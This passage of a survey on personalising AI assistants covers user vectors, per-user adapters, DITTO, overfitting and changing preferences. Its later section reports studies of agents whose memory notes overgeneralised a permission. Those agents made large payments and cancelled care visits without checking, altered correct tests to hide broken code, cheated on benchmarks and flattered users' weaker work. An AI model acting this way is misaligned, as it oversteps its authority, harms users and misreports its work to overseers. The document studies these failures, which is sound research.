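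If whether a response has sources is unrelated to its length or warmth, Yusuf's weights stay near zero and the predictions stay at 50%. The result is worse if sources are correlated with either one. Suppose the sourced response is longer in 80% of pairs, by one point of brevity. Yusuf then picks the longer response 73% of the time, and with enough answers his brevity weight settles at about −1. The model correctly predicts at most 73% of his choices, although 88% is possible, and the assistant starts sending him long answers whether or not they have sources.

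Asking him more questions can't fix this. His reward is w · φ plus a remainder that φ can't express, and his answers can only improve the estimate of w. They also make the system more confident, because its uncertainty is calculated as if some w were correct and shrinks with every answer. A better warning sign is that the accuracy of predictions about his new choices levels off well below the rate at which he makes the same choice when asked again.

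Fixing the problem requires a score for sources. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) distinguishes predicting known raters' choices on new prompts from predicting new people's choices. It also notes that training on raters' feedback assumes the raters represent the eventual users. Including more people like Yusuf among the raters would help later users like him. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) replaces earlier users' data with a language model's guess about the newcomer's weights. That gives a better starting point when earlier data are scarce, but it helps Yusuf only if the model of his choices includes a score for sources. He could also ask for sources, or the developer could train separate weights on his choices, as the next section describes.

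### Whether real users fit the assumption

The best evidence on real people is discouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. It fitted these to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a larger dataset of human choices, using scores based on an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. The Community Alignment sample had 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Deleting the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 people left out of the original fit, personal weights never beat the shared ones, and weights fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

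The method can find personal differences when they are strong. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data, with two groups wanting opposite things, personal weights predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for shared weights. They point out that the method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones the scores represent differently. The participants may mostly have agreed, may have chosen too inconsistently, or may have differed in ways outside the span, as Yusuf does. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is consistent with the reanalysis by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, in which knowing the person barely improved predictions on PRISM.

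Eldagla and colleagues also traced the higher accuracies that *LoRe* had reported to a bug in the released code. The code added stray brackets and quotation marks to rejected responses, so a model could identify those responses without learning anything about preferences. Fixing the bug cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the starting reward model.

They also ran a check that would be useful for any of these methods. They predicted each user's held-out choices with that user's own vector, then with the vector of another user picked at random. For artificial users with assigned preferences, the user's own vector was better by 40 percentage points. On the two real datasets, it made almost no difference whose vector they used.

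## Further training on one user's own examples

A user vector can express only the kinds of preferences on which earlier users differed. Training extra weights on one user's examples avoids this limit, so a model could learn that the user wants sources even if no earlier user cared about them. But that user has to supply all the evidence of their preferences.

### What letters, edits and choices teach a model

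Fine-tuning needs pairs, each with an input and the output the model should have produced. Some personal records already have this form, such as an email and the subject line its author gave it. Others need converting. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, cut each of a person's tweets in two and trained a model to write the second part from the first. The loss for a pair is

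sum over the words the user wrote of −log p(word | input, earlier words)

Suppose a pooled model gives a 5% probability to Marta's usual sign-off, "Thanks, M." The loss there is 3.0, and raising the probability to 60% cuts it to 0.5. But the loss treats every word alike, so the model also becomes more likely to name whichever client she was writing to that month. (The next section deals with such accidents.)

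Further training on Marta's sent emails teaches the model how she writes, which is useful when she wants a draft in her own voice. It doesn't teach the model what she likes to receive. A model fine-tuned on Ines's letters would get better at writing complaints to landlords, but it would learn nothing about two-line comments, because the letters contain none. Marta's sent emails are an unreliable record even of her own style, because she sends many of the assistant's long drafts unedited, so the model would partly be learning from its own writing.

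Edits and choices are better evidence of what someone wants from an assistant. If Marta cuts a draft to three sentences, her edit provides an example of the output she wanted for that request and shows that she preferred the short version to the long one. DPO can use that preference to make the short version more likely and the long one less likely, whereas plain fine-tuning only makes the short version more likely.

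### Low-rank adapters

Storing a full copy of a model for every user would be absurdly expensive. The usual alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to some of its matrices. If a matrix W normally turns an input x into Wx, the adapted model computes

Wx + BAx

Here A condenses the input to a few numbers, and B turns those numbers into an adjustment of the output. The rank is how many numbers A produces. A higher rank allows more complicated adjustments but needs more weights.

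Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, has 32 layers. Each layer has a query matrix, which helps determine which earlier words the model draws on, and a value matrix, which determines what information it takes from them. The query matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the value matrix has 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs. At rank 8, the adapter needs

- 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights for each query matrix
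- 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960 weights for each value matrix
- 32 × (65,536 + 40,960) = 3,407,872 weights in total

That is about 3.4 million weights, or 0.04% of the model. At two bytes each, they take up 7 MB, so adapters for a million users would need about 7 TB, compared with 16,000 TB for a million full copies of the model at 16 GB each. Adapters for larger models, or with more matrices, take more space. Salemi and Zamani's took 55 MB each for FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2022. The provider can keep one copy of the main model in memory and load each user's adapter when a request arrives.

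### One adapter per user

The idea of training an adapter for every user comes from OPPU (One PEFT Per User). PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the general term for methods like LoRA. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested OPPU in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, using LaMP, a benchmark built from real people's reviews, tweets, articles and papers. They first trained Llama-2-7B on each task with other people's data, so that it could produce the right kind of output, such as a movie tag or a headline. They then froze the model and trained a separate adapter on each test user's history. The test users were the 100 people with the longest histories for each task.

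In the table, "retrieval" means putting the four most relevant items from the person's history into the prompt. Word overlap measures how many words the output shares with what the person wrote.

| Task | Not personalised | Retrieval | Adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| News category (accuracy) | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
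| Movie tag (accuracy) | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Product rating (average error in stars) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| News headline (word overlap) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper title (word overlap) | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweet paraphrase (word overlap) | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that OPPU improved on all the prompt-based methods, but their best results mostly come from combining it with those methods. Retrieval alone beat the adapter alone on five of the seven tasks. Some of the gaps are also tiny. On the citation task, which had only 123 questions, the adapter answered three more correctly than the unpersonalised model. Movie tagging had 3,302 questions, which makes the 12-point gain there much more convincing.

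The adapter was most useful when nothing in the history resembled the request. One test kept only the 100 least relevant items in each person's history. On paper titles, retrieval's score fell to 0.475, no better than an unpersonalised model's, while the adapter scored 0.493. The adapter picked up one user's tendency to tag films as "based on a book", which retrieval missed. On tweets, however, retrieval still did better, even with irrelevant examples.

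Salemi and Zamani got much weaker results from adapters than OPPU did. Averaged over seven LaMP tasks, retrieval improved on the unpersonalised FlanT5-XXL by 14.9%, adapters by 1.1%, and the two together by 16.0%. They found that adapters helped more when users had more data, and OPPU's test users had longer histories on most tasks. But history length can't explain the whole difference, because on movie tagging the adapter added 12 points in OPPU's experiment and only 0.1 in Salemi and Zamani's, even though OPPU's users had shorter histories on average (56 items against 87). The base models also differed, and Salemi and Zamani deliberately used no other users' data, so they skipped the step in which OPPU's model first learned the task.

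That step matters because an adapter can raise a score by learning the task instead of the user. As a control, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, trained one adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on many people's data for a task, with no information about who was who. On movie tags it scored 38.6%, against 39.1% for OPPU and 34.5% for the original model, so most of OPPU's gain there had little to do with the individual. On news categories the personal adapters scored 78.1%, against 67.0% for the shared one.

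### Turning a few demonstrations into many comparisons

OPPU's users had dozens or hundreds of past items each. DITTO, which Gârbacea and Tan used as HyPerAlign's opponent, needs fewer than ten. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, start from an assumption that costs the user nothing: whatever she wrote or corrected herself is better than anything the model would have written for the same request. Each of her demonstrations can then beat any number of drafts. The steps are:

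1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations, and keep a copy of the result as a fixed reference.
2. Have the current model write several drafts, for example ten, for each demonstration's request.
3. Build comparisons. In each training batch, 70% rank a demonstration above a current draft, 20% rank one above a draft from an earlier round, and 10% rank a later draft above an earlier one.
4. Train on these comparisons with DPO, penalising drift from the fixed reference.
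5. Write new drafts with the improved model and repeat for a few rounds.

Seven demonstrations with ten drafts each give 70 comparisons between a demonstration and a draft in one round, and 280 over four rounds, in addition to comparisons between drafts. Training makes the user's wording more likely and the model's own habits less likely. GPT-4's emails used stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well" significantly more often than DITTO's.

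The details of the method matter because a model can easily overfit so few examples. In a test on emails and blog posts, the full DITTO method won 70% of comparisons with the alternatives. Writing all the drafts at the start cut this to 57%, and updating the reference model every round cut it to 46%. Training for more than six rounds also made the results worse, probably because DITTO ranks the demonstration above the draft even when the draft is just as good, so training keeps pushing the model away from good text.

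Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, on seven texts by each of 20 authors. GPT-4 then judged which outputs sounded most like the author. The researchers' method, DITTO, won 77% of its comparisons, plain fine-tuning won 65%, and GPT-4 prompted with the same seven texts won 59%.

The DITTO paper also reports a study with 16 people, who each wrote or edited four emails and then compared drafts for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The win rates were 69% for DITTO, 56% for plain fine-tuning, 52% for GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt, and 47% for GPT-4 with instructions the participants wrote themselves. So people found it easier to show what they wanted than to describe it, even though many of them were doctoral students familiar with prompting. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might use four examples much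 better. As in the PReF test, nobody saw drafts tailored to another participant, so some of DITTO's advantage may have come from sounding less like GPT-4.

A model can also learn more from demonstrations than from choices between drafts. One person supplied four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of drafts from the original Mistral model. Training on all 500 choices worked far less well than using DITTO with the four demonstrations. If Marta wants three plain sentences and both drafts are long and flowery, the model can learn very little about what she wants from her choice between them. Briefly fine-tuning the model on the demonstrations before it wrote the pairs helped, but matching DITTO still required more than 500 choices. These results come from one person, so they are only indicative.

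DITTO can train a model to produce text the user wants to receive, as well as text that imitates the user's writing, provided the user's examples show the kind of text wanted. Tom could write two examples of the patient comments he would like on a letter. His letters would be the wrong examples because they would train the model to write letters like his.

### What to keep in weights and what in the prompt

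Training suits a user's style because style affects nearly every word of a response, as do the model's weights. It is less suited to facts about the user, which matter only occasionally and may soon change. *User as Engram* (2026) draws a related distinction between an adapter, which alters the model's calculations on every request, and retrieved text, which leaves the model unchanged but takes up room in the prompt.

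*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared personal adapters with retrieval on Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model. It measured style by how well the model predicted unseen text by 50 authors. A personal adapter made each word of the author's text about 60% more probable on average, while retrieving five passages made it 6% more probable.

Deng tested factual recall with 50 invented users, asking about things their histories did or didn't mention, such as a peanut allergy. When a fact was absent, retrieval correctly reported that 99% of the time. The adapter did so 9% of the time and otherwise made up an answer. Its score rose to 53% when it was given the instruction retrieval already had, to say when it found nothing relevant. Retrieval's 99% is less impressive than it looks, because a system that always answered that the subject hadn't come up would score 100%. When the fact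 was present, retrieval gave it only 35% of the time. The adapter did better, though the paper lists its score as 56% in one place and 74% in another.

The style result may not hold for other models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter's advantage almost vanished and its tendency to invent facts got worse. Deng attributes this to heavier post-training, but two models aren't enough to establish that. In a separate test on real product ratings, restricting the adapted model's output to the digits 1 to 5 raised its accuracy from 31.5% to 100%. People's ratings aren't that predictable, so the test probably leaked the answers.

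*Fast and Accurate* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses retrieval, dividing a user's history between retrieval and training by how similar its items are. The system represents each item as a vector and takes the item in the most crowded region as the centre. It trains an adapter on the items closest to the centre and leaves the rest for retrieval. The adapted model handles new requests near the centre without retrieval, and gets retrieved examples for all others.

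The table gives accuracy on movie tags with Llama-2-7B for three groups of ten users. "Both" means training on the whole history and retrieving from all of it. The last column also gives the share of the history used to train the adapter.

| User's history | Adapter | Retrieval | Both | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most scattered | 52.7% | 59.4% | 57.8% | 60.9% (30%) |
| Middle | 55.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 66.9% (60%) |
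| Most concentrated | 68.0% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% (80%) |

For people with scattered histories, adding an adapter trained on their whole history made retrieval worse. The adapter alone was slightly better than retrieval for people with concentrated histories. The last column somewhat overstates performance, because it shows the best of nine possible divisions on the same questions. But Yang and colleagues then turned the pattern into a fixed rule and applied it to four other tasks, where it again beat the alternatives. Among users with equally concentrated histories, the amount of data made little difference to which method worked best. This fits the movie-tag results, in which more history wasn't associated with a better adapter.

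This approach would train the adapter on Ines's many requests for comments on letters and keep her few tax questions for retrieval. That should suit her different preferences for the two kinds of request.

Any adapter can become outdated when the user's circumstances change. If Marta moves to a new job, she can correct a saved note in seconds, but an adapter still reflects her old job until someone retrains it. *WASP* (2026) aims to update an adapter as new evidence arrives, using resources that don't grow with the length of the history. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) leaves the main model unchanged, stores the history as a compact table of learned vectors, and selects different vectors for each request. It beat personal adapters on PersonaMem, a test of personal memory, with every model tried.

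### Sharing and generating adapters

Most of the resources an adapter requires go into training it. For product ratings, OPPU took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to train each user's adapter. At that rate, a million adapters would take about 333,000 processor-hours, or 38 years on a single processor, plus more time for retraining whenever users' tastes changed.

In *Personalized Pieces*, Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024) avoid most of this by building new adapters from existing ones. They train full adapters for about 50 varied users who agree to share, and split each adapter into pieces, one for each place where the adapter corrects the model. Each piece gets a gate, a short list of numbers that indicates which inputs the piece suits. For a new user, the system runs her history through the model, scores the available pieces at each layer by how well their gates match her history, and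 blends the best few. It stores only which pieces it chose and in what proportions.

This method needed about a seventh of the time and a thirty-eighth of the storage of OPPU. Accuracy was similar on most tasks, but on movie tagging the assembled adapters reached 41%, compared with 46% for OPPU and 34% without personalisation. The method did relatively well for people with fewer than 20 past items, who gain most from borrowing from other users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) proposes LINEUP, which learns shared units from the start and combines them to suit each request.

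Another option is to generate the adapter directly. Profile-to-PEFT, which Tan, Zhang and colleagues introduced and compared with OPPU, does this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. A language model summarises the user's history, and the system adds two relevant past items and converts the text into a vector. The hypernetwork turns that vector into a complete adapter in a single pass. During training on many earlier users, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from the first part of each user's history, and training adjusts the hypernetwork so that the adapted model better predicts the rest.

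Generating an adapter was 33 times faster than training one. The generated adapters were also slightly more accurate on average, scoring 58.0% on classification tasks against 56.8% for OPPU, though OPPU did clearly better on news categories and product ratings. Tan and colleagues also tested users chosen to be unlike those in training, and the generated adapters still did better than OPPU. Training on more varied users helped, but adding users without more variety made little difference. So, as with the user vectors in the last section, how well the method works for someone like Yusuf would depend on whether the training users included anyone similar.

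*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) moves the last step of personalization to the user's own device. The compute-intensive training happens once, elsewhere. Part of that training teaches the hypernetwork to reproduce what the model would have written with the user's examples in its prompt.

Chameleon, the method in *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025), uses no adapter. A model describes a user from as little as one past item, then answers requests both in line with that description and in a neutral way. The system compares the two sets of answers to find directions in the network's internal activity, which it strengthens or removes as the model writes. With Mistral 7B, accuracy at tagging movies rose from 20% to 40%. However, finding the directions from 100 users at once worked better than finding them for each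 user separately, which suggests that much of the improvement wasn't personal.

### Cost, deletion and new base models

Retrieval needs no training, but it makes every prompt longer. For one user in Yang and colleagues' study, an answer took 0.79 seconds with an adapter and 1.78 seconds with retrieval. Training is therefore worthwhile mainly for people who use an assistant a lot. Retrieval also works with any model that accepts a prompt. Attaching an adapter requires access to the model's internals, so a user of a closed assistant can have an adapter only if the provider offers it.

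A provider can delete a retrieved letter by removing it from the store. Removing a letter from an adapter is harder, because its influence is spread over millions of weights. The reliable method is to delete the adapter and train another on the remaining data. This is practical for one person, since training takes 2 minutes for plain fine-tuning on seven demonstrations or 15 for DITTO. An adapter can also reveal some of its training text, so a provider should protect it as carefully as the letters themselves. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* found a lower risk of this than with standard fine-tuning, though some design choices raised it unexpectedly.

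Sharing complicates deletion. If someone withdraws a piece, the system has to rebuild every adapter that contains it, and if their data helped train a hypernetwork, removing their influence may mean retraining the whole network. Salemi and Zamani kept each person's data separate because they feared shared adapters would leak information between users. *Personalized Pieces* addresses this by letting people share only some of their pieces, which limits leaks but doesn't rule them out. Sharing 20% of them worked about as well as sharing all of them.

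Adapters are also tied to the model they were trained on. The correction BA has to match the size of the matrix it corrects, which may differ in a new model. Even when the sizes match, a new training run generally changes what the model's internal numbers represent. An adapter might still work after a small update to the same model, but someone would have to test it. After a bigger change, the provider has to train every adapter again, or retrain the hypernetwork once and regenerate them all. Both options require the users' original examples or profiles, so a provider that protects privacy by deleting the letters after training can't carry the personalisation over. Saved instructions and examples are plain text and can be put directly into the new model's prompt, though the model may respond to them differently.

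## Overfitting to a user's examples

A model overfits to a user when it learns incidental features of her examples that do not hold for her later requests. Its fit to the old examples keeps improving while its responses to new requests get worse. An adapter with millions of weights can easily overfit when trained on only seven demonstrations, but a one-line note in the prompt can also cause overfitting if it states a single remark as a general rule.

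### How much weight the user's own examples deserve

Suppose a developer wants to estimate one number for each user, such as their ideal reply length. Users' true ideals vary around the population average with variance t. Each example from a user is a noisy measurement of that user's ideal, with noise variance s. The developer has enough users to know the population average almost exactly.

Giving everybody the population average produces an expected squared error of t. Using only the average of one user's n examples produces an error of s/n. The developer can also mix the two:

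estimate = w × (user's average) + (1 − w) × (population average)

The error is then w² × s/n + (1 − w)² × t, which is smallest when

w = t / (t + s/n)

The table takes t = 1 and s = 9, so that one example varies much more than users do.

| Examples | Pooled error | Individual error | Best weight on the user's examples | Error of the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
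| 9 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 27 | 1 | 0.33 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 81 | 1 | 0.11 | 90% | 0.10 |

If one unit is 50 words, users' ideal lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, and the length of a single example has a standard deviation of 150 words around its user's ideal. Say the average user wants 500 words and a new user's three examples average 400. The best estimate of her ideal is 475 words. A model that writes 400 words treats the whole 100-word difference as her preference, when on average 75 words of it are chance variation.

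The individual estimate does better than the pooled one only after nine examples, but the mixture does better than both in every row of the table. The population average is therefore a useful starting point for a new user, but combining it with her own data works better from the first example she supplies.

A developer can estimate t and s if the data record which choices came from the same person. The variance within each person's examples gives s. With three examples per person, the variance of users' averages should be t + s/3. Here that total is 4 and s/3 is 3, so t is 1.

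Fitting many traits at once makes overfitting much worse. Suppose a model can adjust 20 traits, but users differ on only two of them. With three examples, the individual fit has an error of 3 on every trait, or 60 in total. The pooled model's total error is 2. The best mixture uses the user's data only on the two traits that vary, which lowers the total error to 1.5.

*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies federated learning, in which many devices train together without sharing their raw data. It proves that pooled training has the best worst-case error when users differ by less than a certain amount, and purely individual training does when they differ by more. Mixing the two can still be worthwhile, because results of this kind usually ignore constant factors, and the best mixture can reduce the error of the better of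 these two methods by at most half. The proof also covers a simpler class of losses than a language model's.

In real systems, accuracy also levels off as the number of examples grows. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a personalised reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 60% accuracy with one past choice per user, 65% with two, and 73% with either three or four.

All of this assumes that the examples come from the same kind of situation as the later requests. Let ρ be the correlation between people's preferences in two situations. Even unlimited examples from the first situation leave an error of t × (1 − ρ²) in the second. If ρ is 0.5 and t is 1, that error is 0.75, the same as with only three examples from the second situation. Copying the user's preference from the first situation exactly gives an error of 2t × (1 − ρ), which here is 1, no better than ignoring the user.

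### Learning the topic instead of the taste

Suppose Ines's last twelve letters were all about her flat. An adapter trained on them learns her taste for short, direct sentences, but it also learns to mention deposits, inventories and mould, which only reflect what happened to her that year. Training reinforces both because both make the training text more probable. When she asks for a letter to her bank, the draft is suitably blunt but mistakenly asks for the return of a deposit. In a real case of the same problem, HyPerAlign reused an ice cream joke in a Thanksgiving invitation.

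Comparisons offer some protection because both responses answer the same prompt, so they mostly share a topic. But a few comparisons can still mislead. Suppose the responses in each pair differ in 100 ways that Ines doesn't care about, such as whether they open with a question. After five choices, each of these features has a 2 in 32 chance of appearing either in every response she chose or in every one she rejected. About six of the 100 will do so by luck. After ten choices, the expected number is 0.2.

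The problem shows up when the model is tested on other subjects, but not on more letters about the flat, where the same coincidence holds. *PersRM-R1* (2025) tested reward models on a person's taste in a different domain from the examples, and found the task hard for them, especially the small ones.

### Applying a preference outside its scope

A model can learn a preference correctly and then apply it where the user didn't intend. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) object in *Cupid* that personalisation research often assumes one fixed set of preferences for all tasks. They built 756 histories of chat sessions in which the user's preference depends on the context. Ines is a mild example of such a user, since she wants bluntness about letters and patience about tax.

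The consequences can be worse than an awkward tone. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) used 100 everyday questions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written on subjects such as health, money and safety, each with a few critical points that a good answer must include. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator and needs a warning about carbon monoxide. When Cahyono added "Prefers short, simple answers" to the assistant's memory, the share of answers missing a critical point rose for all five models, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, the least affected. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers didn't have to leave these points out. With the same preference stored, the Gemini model once included the generator's distance warning in a 23-word answer.

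In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that agents, which are models that act through tools, overgeneralize permissions in the same way. They tested six frontier models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and GPT-5.6. In one session, a user asks the agent to delete some benchmark results from a project folder. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user replies, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent deletes the files and writes a note for future sessions. Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

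In a new session with the note loaded, the user asked the agent to apply the month's payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent applied them without comment in all ten runs, but never applied them unchecked in ten runs without the note.

The full experiment combined 20 small coding chores with six ways of telling the agent to stop asking. The later tasks were 100 coding scenarios and 100 from everyday life. In each, the agent could find a reason to check with the user if it looked. A model judge rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. The instructions for the later tasks even told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions. The table shows how often the Claude models acted without checking in the everyday scenarios with no memory, with a raw transcript of the earlier session, and with their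 own note about it.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

With notes, the rates on the coding scenarios were within nine points of these, so a permission given for coding chores carried over fully to other parts of life. In one case the agent cancelled a visit in which a carer gives glaucoma drops, although nobody had trained the patient's son to give them. The notes also led the agent to skip checks that wouldn't have bothered anyone. In another 100 scenarios, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. With its notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped that check at least 66% of the time, compared with under 1% without memory. Asking the agent to "prioritize speed here" during a chore had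 a similar, usually smaller effect.

Part of the damage happens when the agent writes the note. On a five-level scale of how much they permitted, 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instructions they were based on. The rest happens when the agent reads the note. Even transcripts, which keep the original scope exactly, raised the rate of unsafe actions. Notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, slightly less than the 86% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69-94% for the Claude models, but its notes still made it less careful.

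Memories also changed how the models judged a user's work. In one set of sessions, users described something painful, such as a failed exam, and asked for kindness. With notes from these sessions, all five Claude models became 26 to 35 points more likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the weaker of two, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of errors in the user's mathematics instead of 22%. In another set, users complained that lenient feedback had let their mistakes through and asked for strictness. With notes from those sessions, Opus 4.7 wrongly reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

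In the third experiment, on software testing, the agent first repaired ten outdated tests for correct code, so it was right to change the tests. It then met 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code was broken, for example a permission check that gave an unknown role an administrator's rights. The agent could not edit the code and should have reported the problem. With notes from the earlier repairs, it often changed the test so that the fault no longer showed. Sonnet 5 did this in 82% of runs, compared with 3% without memory, Opus 4.8 in 41% compared with 5%, and GPT-5.6 in 96% compared with 36%. Fable 5's rate rose only from 0% to 5%. Transcripts of the same repairs had almost no effect except on Sonnet 4.6, so the main problem here was what the agents wrote in their notes.

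The notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%, but runs that reached the message limit were counted as honest. Among the runs Fable 5 finished, the rate rose from 22% to 34%.

Liang and colleagues designed every later task to fall outside the memory's scope, so their rates don't show how often this happens to real users. The sessions were short and scripted, and the memory was always in the prompt, whereas a deployed system might not retrieve it. Five of the six models come from one company. The testing results rest on only six notes per model at each length of history, which may be why Opus 4.8 hid 41% of faults after ten repairs but 18% after fifteen. Still, the comparison with no memory isolates the memory's effect, and the differences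 for several models are too large to dismiss.

Memory itself is often harmless. On the questions about task boundaries in *MemTrapBench* (2026), accuracy was 92% with no memory, 94% with ordinary memory and 31% with memory designed to mislead.

### Keeping a preference that has changed

Marta used to want short drafts and gave her assistant fifty examples of them. She later mentioned that she had moved to the legal department, where colleagues expected every reason in writing. She never stated a new preference, and the assistant kept writing short drafts, following examples that had been accurate when she gave them.

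*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such changes. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, some of whom go through life events that alter their preferences. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference in that conversation. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks. The model later has to choose from five responses the one that suits her now, and one of the other four fits her old preference.

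The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the questions right, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. When a preference had changed, all 25 models chose the outdated option in more than a quarter of their errors, the share expected if errors were spread evenly. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so they had not simply lost the event in a long history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

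The accuracy figures understate how well the models do. The researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history, which lowers the scores. Some of the errors are also reasonable guesses, because the data generator picked one new preference among several that would have made sense. A promotion, for example, doesn't logically imply a dislike of Socratic discussion.

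The same researchers also found evidence that keeping an old preference is often correct. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned new experience might affect, once before the experience and again two weeks later. Only 17.5% of 470 such events were followed by a change of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the six ratings. Many planned experiences are smaller than a change of job, but an assistant would usually be wrong to discard what it knows about Marta after every piece of news. In the formula, an event lowers ρ, so the assistant should give her old examples less weight without discarding them.

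Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) describes a newer study that, if its account is right, avoids some of the ambiguity. The study tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models were nearly perfect when users stated a change outright, but got only 2.2-13.3% right when an event implied it. People got 93.3%, which suggests that the events pointed to a clear answer. Presenting the task as an ordinary conversation instead of a test raised accuracy by 52 points, but assistants then began to override preferences that users had stated. The article is a summary written by an AI model, so these figures are much less secure than HorizonBench's.

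### Remedies and what each gives up

A drift penalty, which keeps the personalised model close to its starting point, is the most direct way to put the mixture formula into practice. In the example of reply length, the best mixture is the estimate that minimises

(n/s) × (estimate − user's average)² + (1/t) × (estimate − population average)²

The right strength for the penalty is therefore 1/t, which is weaker the more users differ. Making it four times too strong would cut the weight on three examples from 25% to 8%. The β in DPO plays a similar role, though it penalises changes in probabilities. The penalty disadvantages people with unusual tastes. A single penalty usually covers everything the model might learn, so a setting that stops it from learning Ines's deposits also slows it in learning that Yusuf wants sources.

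Mixing other people's examples into the training data, as personalised DPO's generic term does, also pulls the model towards the average. The pull is strongest in the respects where the user differs from those people, and the method requires access to their data. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) starts a new user from a population model but, as a safeguard, compares that model's predictions with those of a learner fitted to each user separately. If the population model is worse at predicting past users' choices, the individual learner chooses which comparisons to show instead.

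A system can also report the uncertainty in its estimate of a user's preferences. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer a range of plausible weights for a user's preferences from her comparisons, and use the mean of that range to blend several specialised models. In simulations, the 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated users followed the method's assumptions, so real users' weights would probably fall outside the intervals more often.

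Stopping training early works because the model starts at the pooled solution and moves gradually towards the user's examples. If each pass over the data closed a tenth of the remaining distance, three passes would put 27% of the weight on the user, close to the ideal for three examples, and 22 passes would put 90% on her. But the model learns some things later than others, so stopping early may miss a real preference that shows up in only one or two of her examples.

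Choosing when to stop training, or how strong a penalty to use, requires examples that the model hasn't trained on. These should include other kinds of task, since only a letter to the bank would reveal that the adapter has overfitted to deposits. But a user with seven demonstrations can't set many aside, and a small test gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. Seven correct predictions out of ten are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Developers can instead choose one setting that works well across thousands of users, but then they can't be sure it works for a particular user.

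These four training remedies do little about a broad note in the prompt. For such notes, the obvious step is to record the scope along with the preference. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each memory as a claim with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and its current status. The status distinguishes among claims that were never true, preferences that have changed, and facts that are still true but that the user has asked the assistant to stop using. Narrow records make the assistant less helpful in new situations, because Ines may have to ask for bluntness again with every new kind of document. And as the results for narrow notes and transcripts showed, a model can still apply a preference too broadly even when its prompt gives the scope accurately.

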